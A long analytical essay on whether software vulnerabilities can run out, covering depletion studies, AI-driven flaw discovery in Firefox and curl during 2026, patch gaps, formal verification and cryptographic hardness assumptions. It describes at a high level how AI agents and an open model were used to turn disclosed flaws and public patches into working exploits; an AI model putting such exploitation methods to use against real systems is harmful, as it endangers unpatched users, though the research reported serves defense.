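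Sharing warnings between organizations could help in the same way, but each organization would pay for its own contribution while everyone benefited. Bono argues that organizations will therefore share too little, and that they may also spend too much on private protection that only diverts attackers to others. Bono presents this as an economic argument that goes beyond what the model proves. It suggests that how well defenders fare depends on cooperation as well as technology.

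### Defenders who invest little

All these models are much less reassuring if defenders don't spend the money. Murphy and Stone argue that offensive-then-defensive scaling describes companies such as Google, which expect capable attackers and invest accordingly, but not what they call trailing-edge organizations, which rely on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. In a British government survey they cite, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication.

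An organization that installs no repairs gets no protection from the flaws other people find. In the model with ten flaws, an attacker who finds 8 can use all 8 against it, and the later stage in which growth favors the defense never arrives. The attacker may not need to search at all, because announcing a repair reveals the flaw.

The credit-reporting company Equifax received a warning about one such flaw in March 2017 and began repairing its systems at once, but missed an old web application. Attackers entered through it in May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Attackers now need much less time. Cosandal and colleagues describe a 2026 campaign in which someone used hundreds of AI agents to exploit recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The first successful break-in took under four hours, and the attacker compromised at least 440 installations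 in 48 countries.

Spending little on security may have been a reasonable gamble when skilled attackers were scarce, because a small company with poor defenses could expect most of them to ignore it. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attacks cheap enough that many more of these companies become worth attacking. The companies could then spend more on security, but probably only after serious losses, and replacing old systems can take years.

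This makes installing defenses at least as important as inventing them. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) used mathematical models to compare several possible advances. They found that better ways to discover flaws could help attackers more than defenders, and that automating the writing of attack programs would help attackers more than automating the writing of repairs would help defenders. But installing repairs faster could matter more than either kind of automation.

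Suppliers can do some of this work for customers who would never do it themselves, and Murphy and Stone expect trailing-edge organizations to benefit as the makers of their software improve. But this help depends on the supplier still existing. After programmers fixed Heartbleed, a serious flaw discovered in widely used encryption software in 2014, many owners of firewalls and industrial control systems had to wait weeks for manufacturers to pass on the fix. Some manufacturers had gone out of business, and their customers never received it.

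## Software flaws: has a stock of vulnerabilities ever been measured running out?

No large program in wide use and under active development has yet clearly run out of security flaws. The best evidence of depletion comes from old code that its developers had stopped changing. Reports of new flaws in that code became rarer over several years but did not cease. In 2026 AI systems made searching for flaws much cheaper, and the developers of the Firefox browser and of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, fixed record numbers of them but were still finding more in November.

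Software is a useful test of the saturation argument because people keep records of its flaws. The international CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalog lists most publicly disclosed flaws, and developers can usually tell from old versions of the code when a flaw was introduced. Attackers and defenders also search for the same flaws, as they do in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. But the number of flaws found depends on how hard people looked as well as on how many there were. A falling count can mean that the flaws are running out, or only that searchers have moved on to another program.

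### Early attempts to measure depletion

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla doubted that looking for software flaws was worthwhile. He thought attackers would rarely have found the same flaws anyway, so the search could be worthwhile only if it noticeably reduced the number left. To test this, he took published flaws from a United States government database and looked for a decline in the rate of discovery, both as particular operating systems aged and among flaws that had entered software in the same year. He found no clear decline, but his data were too noisy to rule out slow depletion.

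Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter did detect depletion a year later, in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers pay unusual attention to security, and traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years and fifteen versions to the version in which each first appeared. Eighty-seven were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these old flaws became significantly less frequent over time, as they should if the stock was shrinking.

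The number of flaws left in OpenBSD's old code declined slowly. Ozment and Schechter put their median lifetime at 2.6 years at least, since flaws not yet reported would lengthen it. If half of the remaining flaws disappeared every 2.6 years, one in sixteen would be left after about a decade and one in a thousand after 26 years. Meanwhile the developers kept writing new code, which contained the other 53 vulnerabilities. About 61 percent of the lines in the final version dated from before the study, and that code had produced about 62 percent of the flaws.

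RAND, an American research organization, later obtained evidence that public records lack. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. The underlying flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

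Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7 percent of the flaws in such a stockpile each year. This low rate supports Rescorla's suspicion that attackers and defenders mostly find different flaws. But Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, who studied public reports to software makers in the same year, estimated that 15 to 20 percent of flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year. The two studies drew on very different collections. A private group has good reason to keep flaws that others are unlikely to notice, so its stockpile probably understates how often people independently find the same flaw.

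### Why the last flaws take longest to find

Engineers knew well before these studies that programs become reliable more slowly than simple theories predict. In *Murphy's Law, the Fitness of Evolving Species, and the Limits of Software Reliability* (1999), Robert Brady, Ross Anderson and Robin Ball used methods from statistical physics to explain why. They showed that the failure rate of a large program under test tends to fall roughly in inverse proportion to testing time, and compared this result with measurements from commercial software.

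In simplified form, the reasoning starts with some flaws being much rarer than others. A flaw that takes an average of 1,000 hours of testing to find has a 37 percent chance of remaining after 1,000 hours. By then, testers have almost certainly removed any flaw that takes 10 hours to find, while one that takes 100,000 hours is almost certainly still present but rarely causes a failure. Most of the remaining failures therefore come from flaws that take about 1,000 hours to find. After 10,000 hours of testing, most failures come from flaws ten times rarer, and failures are about a tenth as frequent.

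If each tenfold range of rarity contains the same number of flaws, the failure rate is

*c*/*t*

Here *t* is the total testing time, and *c* is the number of flaws that testers find each time *t* grows by a factor of about 2.7. A program that must run for a million hours between failures therefore needs roughly a million hours of testing.

This pattern is bad for defenders. If they test for *T* hours and repair what they find, an attacker who then tests for *A* hours can expect to find

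*c* × ln(1 + *A*/*T*)

flaws that they missed. With equal effort on both sides, the attacker finds 0.69*c*, whether each side spends a thousand hours or a billion. Defenders who test ten times as long as the attacker reduce this to about 0.1*c*. Only a growing lead makes them steadily safer, whereas in offensive-then-defensive scaling they eventually benefit even when both sides grow together.

The two models disagree because a finite program can't follow the *c*/*t* curve forever. Once testing has gone on much longer than the rarest flaw takes to find, few flaws remain and the failure rate drops exponentially. Much of the 2026 argument about software is over how far away that point is. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM estimated that about a third of the flaws in some large programs would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. But 100,000 computers running at once accumulate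 5,000 years in less than three weeks. If machines can also reason about code, they may find flaws without waiting for a failure.

### Firefox and the claim that defects are finite

In February 2026, Mozilla began using Anthropic's Claude models to search its Firefox browser for flaws on a large scale. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports from Claude Opus 4.6 in two weeks, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla fixed more than 100 of the bugs the model had found, 22 of them security flaws. An early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then identified 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in a single release in April.

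In Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Brian Grinstead, Christian Holler and Frederik Braun describe giving a model one file at a time, telling it that the file contained a bug, and asking it to find the bug and build a test that triggered it. Because the model had to run the test, it could discard many of its own false alarms. The engineers ran many of these searches in parallel, removed duplicates and passed the remaining bugs to people to fix. More than 100 people contributed code. The disclosed flaws included one that had been in Firefox for 15 years and another that had been there for 20.

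Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that normal behavior, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. One such flaw usually isn't enough to take over a computer, because Firefox confines each website to a restricted process and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get out. Mozilla generally doesn't build complete attacks to test whether they work. The figure of 271 is therefore a count of weaknesses, many of which might never have been useful to anyone.

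In April as a whole, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws. Besides the 271, these included 41 reported by outsiders and another 111 that Mozilla's own staff found with AI models and older methods. The increase was abrupt. Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 flaws in every month of 2025, including 31 in April, according to figures that the programmer Simon Willison copied from Mozilla's chart.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will now be able to find them all. Developers had never expected to eliminate every exploitable flaw, and had instead tried to make attacks too expensive for most people. Attackers had an advantage because they could spend months of expert work looking for one flaw, while defenders could not put that much work into every part of the code. Mozilla argues that the new model removes this advantage, because Mozilla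 had found no kind of flaw that people could discover and the model could not. The model had also found nothing that an elite human researcher could not have found. Mozilla inferred that a browser built in parts that people can understand does not conceal kinds of flaw that they cannot imagine.

The first half of that conclusion is true of any fixed program, including one whose failure rate follows the *c*/*t* curve for a century. The second half depends on how many flaws remain and how rare they are, neither of which can be inferred from the count of 271. Clive Robinson, a reader commenting on *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), pointed out that the count came from an initial evaluation and was probably a minimum. About two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla's engineers acknowledged that they had not found all the browser's existing flaws.

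A continuous monthly series would help to settle the matter, but the published figures after April count different things:

| Date | Security flaws fixed in Firefox | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 31 | the whole month |
| February 2026 | 61 | the whole month |
| March 2026 | 76 | the whole month |
| April 2026 | 423 | the whole month |
| July 2026 | 60, plus three groups of unstated size | Firefox 153 only |
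| August 2026 | 54, plus four groups of unstated size | Firefox 154 only |
| Late October 2026 | 167 | Firefox 159 only |

Mozilla's advisories for July (Mozilla, 2026) and August (Mozilla, 2026) still grouped most of the flaws that its own staff had found. Most of the 60 flaws in July's list therefore came from outsiders, who had reported only 41 in all of April. Later in the year, Mozilla began listing internal finds one by one. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains the change and warns that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

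The October figure of 167 repairs, from TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026), is lower than April's, but it covers one release instead of a month. Firefox 150, the April release with the 271 flaws, contained at least 316 repairs after a cycle of about four weeks. By October, numbered releases were coming about every two weeks, so the weekly rate was similar. This comparison is rough, partly because Mozilla also ships smaller updates between numbered releases, but it doesn't suggest that the supply had nearly run out.

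Other reports are consistent with this. *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81 previously undisclosed flaws in Firefox since April. Security repairs took up 27 percent of the Firefox team's engineering effort by late November, up from about 10 percent a year earlier, according to 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*. The same report says Google fixed a record 429 flaws in Chrome in June. The number of flaws found might still be about to fall, since the first thorough search of an old program produces a backlog. Eight months of large numbers are too few to tell a long backlog from a nearly endless supply.

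### curl and the age of its flaws

Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, estimates that it has about 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. At 176,000 lines, it is much smaller than a browser, and developers had examined it heavily before 2026. It should therefore be one of the better programs for testing whether flaws run out.

Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, proposes two signs that a project's stock of flaws is running out. The age of newly reported flaws should fall toward zero, because tools that can find nearly every flaw should leave only recent mistakes to find. Developers should also have fewer bugs to fix. When he plotted curl's records in the spring of 2026, the average and median age of its vulnerabilities had not begun to fall, and neither had the rate of bug fixes. "I don't think we are close to zero bugs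 yet," he wrote, while warning that a single project is weak evidence.

His measure of age would also respond slowly, because it covers every vulnerability ever found in curl. If 180 vulnerabilities had an average age of seven years and developers then found eight new ones, the average would only fall to 6.7. The age of each year's discoveries would be a more sensitive guide. But when a better tool starts finding old flaws, that age would be high even if few of them remain, so it would be most informative after the backlog had gone.

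Through 2025, curl received more than twice as many security reports as in earlier years. By late spring 2026 the rate had doubled again, to more than one a day. Many AI-written reports in 2025 were nonsense, but in 2026 about 15 or 16 percent of reports described a real vulnerability, as high a share as before such reports became common. In April Stenberg expected the project to publish about 50 vulnerabilities that year, but by November it had confirmed 81. Before the April release, it had published 180 in its entire history.

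Stenberg's release notes and running totals give the following counts for 2026:

| curl release | Days since the previous release | Vulnerabilities fixed | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 49 | 8 | 1.1 |
| June | 56 | 18 | 2.3 |
| September | 70 | 9 | 0.9 |
| October | 42 | 22 | 3.7 |

The September figure is lower because the maintainers were exhausted and accepted no vulnerability reports in July, not because flaws had become scarcer. Stenberg (2026) describes the month off as possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

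A scan with Mythos in May, which Stenberg describes in a post collected with *curl up 2026 summary*, also shows how a low count can mislead. The model examined 178,000 lines and listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. After several hours of checking, the curl team agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also reported about twenty bugs that the model did not classify as security flaws. Earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, and Stenberg noted that new bugs were slowly becoming harder to find.

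The next three releases fixed 49 vulnerabilities, including the one from the scan, which suggests that curl was not nearly clean when it was scanned. Some may have entered the code after May, but it is unlikely that most did, given how old curl's flaws usually are. One of the 22 fixed in October was the first of high severity in three years. A researcher at Anthropic found it with the company's newer scanning service, in the part of curl that handles uploads over a common web protocol. If a long list of conditions were met, it could have let a malicious server run its own code on the user's machine. Stenberg considered a successful attack unlikely and a crash more likely.

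The same service reported 45 more supposed vulnerabilities in November. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were bugs with no security importance, and four were mistaken. The confirmed share of 11 percent was lower than for other reports that year. This might be because serious flaws were becoming scarce or because the team had started to demand more before calling anything a vulnerability. That stricter standard makes curl's later totals smaller, whereas Mozilla's new way of counting makes its later totals larger.

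### Estimating how many flaws remain

Duplicate discoveries can give a better estimate of how many flaws a program contains than a simple count can. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them, put them back, and later catch 100 more. If five of the second catch have marks, the lake probably holds about 2,000 fish; if 50 do, it probably holds about 200. Similarly, if two teams search a program independently and keep finding the same flaws, they have probably found most of the flaws in it.

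Stenberg has noticed that researchers who use AI now send curl very detailed duplicates of one another's reports. This may be a sign that curl's flaws are running out, but it may only mean that researchers are using similar models, which could keep finding the same flaws while many others remain. Either way, the duplicates fit Murphy and Stone's expectation that attackers with similar tools will mostly find flaws already repaired. RAND's 5.7 percent came from a time when searchers relied much more on individual skill, and the figure for AI-assisted searchers could be far higher.

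It is harder to say whether a stronger model would find different flaws. Bobby Holley of Mozilla told Wired, in remarks quoted by TechSpot, that as far as his team could tell, automated tools could now cover "the full space of vulnerability-inducing bugs." Stenberg's experience partly supports this, since the AI systems that examined curl found only new instances of familiar kinds of mistakes. But people can only compare a search with other searches, so they would not notice a kind of flaw that no current method detects. Many earlier searches also missed the October flaw in curl, even though it was a very familiar kind of mistake.

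Unusual combinations of options may also expose an enormous number of minor flaws. Stenberg describes AI systems that try strange sequences of curl's options until something unexpected happens, and he calls the number of possible combinations "almost infinite". Most of these sequences would never occur in a real application so, as with random genomes, the danger is smaller than the number of combinations suggests. Somebody still has to check each report in case it describes a real danger.

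Developers can sometimes block many flaws with one change instead of finding each flaw separately. In recent years researchers had shown Mozilla several ways out of Firefox's restricted process that all depended on altering certain shared objects in the browser's more trusted part. Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default. Its engineers later read the records of the AI searches and saw the models repeatedly try this route and fail. The saturation argument depends on general defenses like this one, which protect against flaws that nobody has discovered.

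Such defenses usually cover only part of the problem. Many flaws in curl are memory errors, which the C programming language allows and newer languages such as Rust mostly prevent. But by Stenberg's count, a memory-safe language would have prevented only 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, or about 17 percent. He also expects that converting all of curl would introduce many new problems before it removed old ones.

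### New code and new mistakes

Even a perfect search would clear flaws only from the version searched. The curl project accepts about ten changes a day, and Stenberg says some of them introduce flaws. The *v*/*s* calculation describes this steady arrival of new flaws.

AI tools can reduce the number of new flaws that enter software. They already review proposed changes to curl and regularly catch mistakes before developers accept the changes, though some mistakes still get through. In the spring, Mozilla was planning to scan each change as it entered Firefox.

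AI may also make the problem larger. Mozilla acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that as AI writes more software, programs could outgrow human understanding, and their flaws might become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Mozilla's optimism depends on Firefox remaining a program that people can reason about. Companies can choose to keep their software understandable, but this may be hard for a company whose competitors are adding features with AI.

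A program that stops changing is much more likely to run out of flaws. The computer scientist Donald Knuth stopped adding features to TeX, his typesetting program, around 1990 and has paid people who find errors in it. By the 2010s he was publishing corrections only once every several years, though he still made some in 2014 and more in 2021. These were ordinary errors in a program that is much smaller than a browser and that few people have any reason to attack. TeX shows that discoveries can become rare once the developer stops adding features, which the makers of browsers and operating systems can't easily do.

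### From a published repair to a protected user

A user is safe from a flaw only after someone has found it, judged how serious it is, fixed it, released the new version and installed it. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) divides the process for Chrome into much the same stages, ending with restarting the browser. AI has sped up finding flaws more than any other stage. One flaw it found in Chrome had been there for more than 13 years, and after Google fixed it, the fix still had to reach every user.

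The patch gap is the time between when a patch is published and when it reaches users' computers. In open-source projects such as Firefox, anyone can read the changed code, so a patch may reveal the flaw while most users are still unprotected. Rescorla worried about this in 2005, when working backward from a patch to an attack took considerable skill and time.

That is no longer true. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM 5.3, an AI model that anyone can download, could do the work by itself. Their team at the research organization Epoch AI used only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. For all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, the model produced an attack that could read a file from the computer of anyone who visited a web page. Each attack cost about $1,000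 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Preparing the experiment cost over $100,000.

Because of Firefox's layers of protection, attacks on the latest versions needed a second, unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Mozilla, which repaired it in late October. The team also spent about $100,000 on similar attempts against Chrome, which failed, though Ament and colleagues caution that a stronger model or better instructions might have succeeded. Both browsers now release updates every week, but an attacker who needs only 12 hours still has most of that week to attack. Developers could also keep repairs private until they are ready to release them.

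Many copies of a program never get the fix. Stenberg describes a meeting with a large American power company that had found an outdated copy of curl's code on its Windows computers and asked him to update it. He had to refuse because thousands of applications include their own copies, each built differently, and replacing one without knowing which application needed it would probably break something. Only that application's maker could replace it safely, and the Heartbleed repairs showed that some makers no longer exist.

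The people who make repairs can also become the bottleneck. Since October 26, the curl project has asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly because its maintainers can no longer handle the volume in private. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that the surge in newly discovered flaws could cause more outages if organizations handle it badly. Ajit Varma, who runs Firefox, is more hopeful because he thinks AI is letting engineers fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. In ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), Josh Aas thinks nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will gain overall.

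Ordinary organizations that are attacked often lack defenses that already exist. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, by the news site CyberScoop, the agency judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not novel. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

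This finding bears directly on the fifth step of the saturation argument, which requires people to put defenses in place everywhere and maintain them. The victims of these attacks had not fully adopted the affordable defenses available to them. The agency could judge only the attacks it knew about, and the most skillful attackers are the most likely to escape notice. But the finding suggests that even if people stopped discovering new flaws tomorrow, attackers would still have plenty of weaknesses to exploit.

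### Flaws outside software

The biggest difference between physical dangers and software flaws is how people repair them. A developer can change a line of code and send the result to a billion devices for almost nothing. A vaccine is perhaps the nearest equivalent for the human body, but people have to manufacture it, transport it and give it to one person at a time. Since so many organizations neglect free updates that take minutes to install, there is little reason to expect everyone to adopt defenses that require construction or medical treatment.

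Searching for flaws is also much safer in software. Mozilla's engineers can crash a private copy of Firefox millions of times without hurting anyone, and they can usually repair a flaw before telling others about it. A laboratory can't release thousands of pathogens to learn which ones would spread. Even creating a pathogen to study it can put people at risk from an accident or theft, and a description of a dangerous one may help an attacker for years before there is a treatment. Defenders of physical systems will therefore search less thoroughly or accept risks that programmers don't face.

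The saturation argument is in one respect stronger for physical dangers than for software. Programmers add flaws every day, but the laws of physics don't change and the human body changes very slowly, so the list of ways to exploit them might end, at least for dangers that don't depend on newly built systems. However, a weakness discovered in the body doesn't get fixed the way a browser flaw usually does.

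Software developers also learn from the flaws they miss. An attack on some users leads to a repair that protects the rest, and defenders use the record of past attacks to decide where to look next. A civilization can use the same method against limited disasters. But if a single attack could destroy it, the civilization would need a defense in place before the first one, and would have no count of earlier failures to help it judge whether that defense was good enough.

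## Defenses that can be proved, and what the proofs leave out

A mathematical proof can establish that a program has no flaws of the kind the proof covers, which no amount of searching can do. If a program provably never writes outside its own memory, nobody will ever find an input that makes it do so, whatever their resources or skill. Proof is therefore the best candidate for closing a vulnerability permanently, and in 2026 AI made proofs much easier to produce. But every proof is about a mathematical description of a system, and the real system may not match that description.

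### A small example

Formal verification means proving that a program has a stated property, with a computer checking every step of the proof. Take a program that finds the midpoint of two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, by adding them, halving the sum and rounding down. The property to prove is that if *a* is no larger than *b*, the midpoint lies between them. Since *a* ≤ *b*,

2*a* ≤ *a* + *b* ≤ 2*b*

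Halving everything puts (*a* + *b*)/2 between *a* and *b*. Rounding down can't take the result below *a*, because *a* is a whole number.

This short argument covers every possible pair. If each number can be anything from zero to about 2.1 billion, there are about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs, and a computer testing a billion pairs a second would need almost 150 years to try them all.

Yet the program fails on many real computers. A common format for whole numbers has a maximum of 2,147,483,647. Larger sums wrap around to negative numbers, so the midpoint of 1.5 billion and 2 billion comes out as about −397 million. In 2006 the programmer Joshua Bloch described this mistake in the search routine he had written for Java, where it had gone unnoticed for about nine years. A well-known textbook contained the same mistake in a program its author had proved correct.

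The textbook proof was valid for mathematical integers, which have no maximum. A proof checker that modeled the computer's actual arithmetic would have rejected it. Programmers can avoid the oversized sum by computing *a* + (*b* − *a*)/2, and the proof then holds on the real machine too.

### From seL4 to 123 libraries

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what all the other programs can do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, explain that its roughly 8,700 lines of code have a machine-checked proof of functional correctness, meaning that the code does exactly what its specification describes for every input. The project took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that rate, verifying curl would take about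 400 person-years, and its developers would have to update the proof every time they changed the code.

AI has changed how much work these proofs take. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes the verification of xv6, a small operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. The researchers planned the proof and had AI agents write most of it, which took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines. Nobody has to read those lines, because the proof checker accepts only valid steps. The researchers also found 11 bugs in xv6 during the work.

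One of their theorems is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few specified error messages. The theorem holds with eight processor cores running at once, and even if the power fails at any moment. It doesn't guarantee that the system will print anything, so a computer that never printed would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can check whether the system prints by running it. They have not yet proved that one program can't leak data to another.

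A larger project began with software already in wide use. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and its partner Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Developers had already written fuzz tests for these libraries, which feed a library enormous numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes. Claude proved that the tests would pass on every input below a certain size.

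EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for inputs under 64 megabytes, the programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion (an assertion is a condition the programmer expected always to be true). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. It also reports that Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

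A proof of this kind for a library like libexpat covers only single-threaded test programs, which do one thing at a time, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip and the Linux operating system. Most phones and laptops use other kinds of chip. The proof doesn't cover a program that calls the library in a way the tests don't, or gives it a larger file than they do. Nor does it rule out the library misreading a file without crashing.

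Mistakes of that last kind are logic bugs, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as conflicts between what software does and the implicit rules for how it should work. If a shop's website shows one customer another customer's invoices, nothing crashes, so a proof that the software never crashes would still be valid. To rule out such a bug, someone has to write the rule down. This is possible when a precise standard exists. For example, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published definition.

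Within these limits, proof can stop new flaws from arriving, which searching can't. In the *v*/*s* calculation, the stock of flaws never reaches zero while new ones keep arriving. If developers accept only changes that come with a proof, *v* is zero for the kinds of flaw the proof covers, however much code they write. The fourth step of the saturation argument, that every danger has an affordable defense, is most secure for these kinds of flaw.

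### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a result that seems to make this impossible. He proved that no general method can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will print "hello world". Take any program, and write a second one that runs the first silently and prints "hello world" if the first ever finishes. The checker's result for the second program would then show whether the first finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can determine this for all programs. For instance, before Lander and Parkin found their counterexample to Euler's conjecture, nobody knew whether a program searching for one would ever stop.

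But engineers don't need a method that works for every program, because they choose which programs to write. They can limit how many times each loop repeats and keep the code simple enough to reason about. They can also use a checker that rejects any program it can't verify. This checker will reject some good programs, which programmers must then rewrite, but it never approves a bad one. The Rust compiler prevents most memory errors this way.

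Rice's theorem is a bigger problem for a defender who has to judge programs written by strangers, because no scanner can recognize all harmful software without also rejecting some harmless software. The defender can avoid having to judge a program by confining it. For example, a user of the verified xv6 can run an unknown program in a sandbox, which restricts what the program can do. The program can still print anything, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that it can't corrupt the kernel and that the system will behave as specified after the next restart.

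### How verified systems still fail

A valid proof is useless if it proves the wrong statement. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which researchers asked an AI system to translate a false algebraic claim into formal language. The claim was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system added the condition that *x* is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false claim became provable.

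A proof checker can accept a statement that doesn't mean what its writer intended, and this is not rare. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which an AI agent wrote graduate-level mathematical statements for Lean, a widely used proof checker. Lean accepted 89.5 percent as well formed, but only 60.5 percent meant what they were supposed to mean. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, people will need to put more of their effort into deciding what to prove.

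The description of the program can also be wrong. When researchers asked Claude to describe how a particular database program keeps its copies consistent, it gave essentially the textbook version of the method, which had little to do with the actual code. One remedy is to prove things about the compiled program, the instructions the processor runs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports such a proof for a program on x86 processors, the type in most servers and many laptops. The result holds even if the compiler that produced the program has bugs. The work on xv6 and the 123 libraries used the same approach.

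Such proofs still assume that the hardware behaves as modeled. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the formal model of RISC-V chips that they had planned to rely on. Even a correct model describes only how a chip should behave, and real chips can behave differently. In 2014 researchers showed that on many memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells could change the contents of neighboring rows. Attackers later used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to take control of computers. A proof that a program never alters a certain piece of memory does not protect that memory from Rowhammer.

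Proofs may also cover less of a product than its users think. According to Symbolic Software (2026), a consultancy critical of the library's makers, a formally verified cryptographic library produced wrong outputs because of a bug in one of its internal components. Bhargavan (2026), writing for Cryspen, which develops the library, says in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that documentation should state exactly what the proofs cover and what they assume. Gunton describes another company that announced a project to verify all the core components of a system for proving that computations ran correctly, but the finished work covered only certain parts, and reviewers later found gaps that nobody had known about.

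Nearly every proof leaves out human behavior. The seL4 kernel can stop a program from reading a file it has no permission to read, but an administrator can still give permission to the wrong program, or give a password to an impostor.

### Perfect secrecy and hard problems

Cryptography has one defense that no discovery can break, the one-time pad. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message. Wherever the key has a 1, the sender flips the matching bit of the message (0 becomes 1, and 1 becomes 0), and the receiver flips it back.

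Suppose an eavesdropper thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a certain bit of the message is 1, and then intercepts a 0. The key bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the interception was equally likely whatever the message. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the message bit is 1 is now

(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7

The eavesdropper has learned nothing about the message, and more computing power wouldn't help, because the intercepted text doesn't contain the information needed to recover it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, called this property perfect secrecy in a 1949 paper and proved that it requires a key at least as long as the message.

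Shannon's proof that a one-time pad is unbreakable assumes that each key is used only once. During the Second World War, the Soviet Union printed some pages of its pads twice. Combining two messages encrypted with the same key cancels out the key, and American codebreakers eventually read all or part of about 3,000 Soviet messages without contradicting the proof.

A website can't give every possible visitor a secret key in advance, so it uses public-key cryptography, which relies on problems that seem too hard to solve. RSA, for example, depends on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could find them efficiently. Governments and companies are therefore moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems they hope are hard for quantum computers too.

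Cryptographers do publish security proofs for such systems, but the proofs are conditional. They show that anyone who could break the system could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers assume is hard. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) criticizes a 2012 paper that claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for one such system. The proof assumes that certain problems about ideal lattices, a highly structured kind of lattice, are hard, and the blog argues that no expert would now advocate relying on that assumption.

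These assumptions can fail suddenly. SIKE, a post-quantum system built on ideas from 2011, survived several rounds of a competition to choose new US standards. In 2022 two researchers used a theorem from 1997 to break its smallest version in about an hour on an ordinary processor. An assumption can also turn out to be false without any practical effect. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many results about hard problems. But Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm tries every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

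### The lattice results of November 2026

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. One of the main problems in lattice cryptography amounts to finding a list of secret numbers from many equations that are each slightly wrong. School algebra would find the numbers if the equations were exact, but here its usual steps make the small errors grow until they hide the answer.

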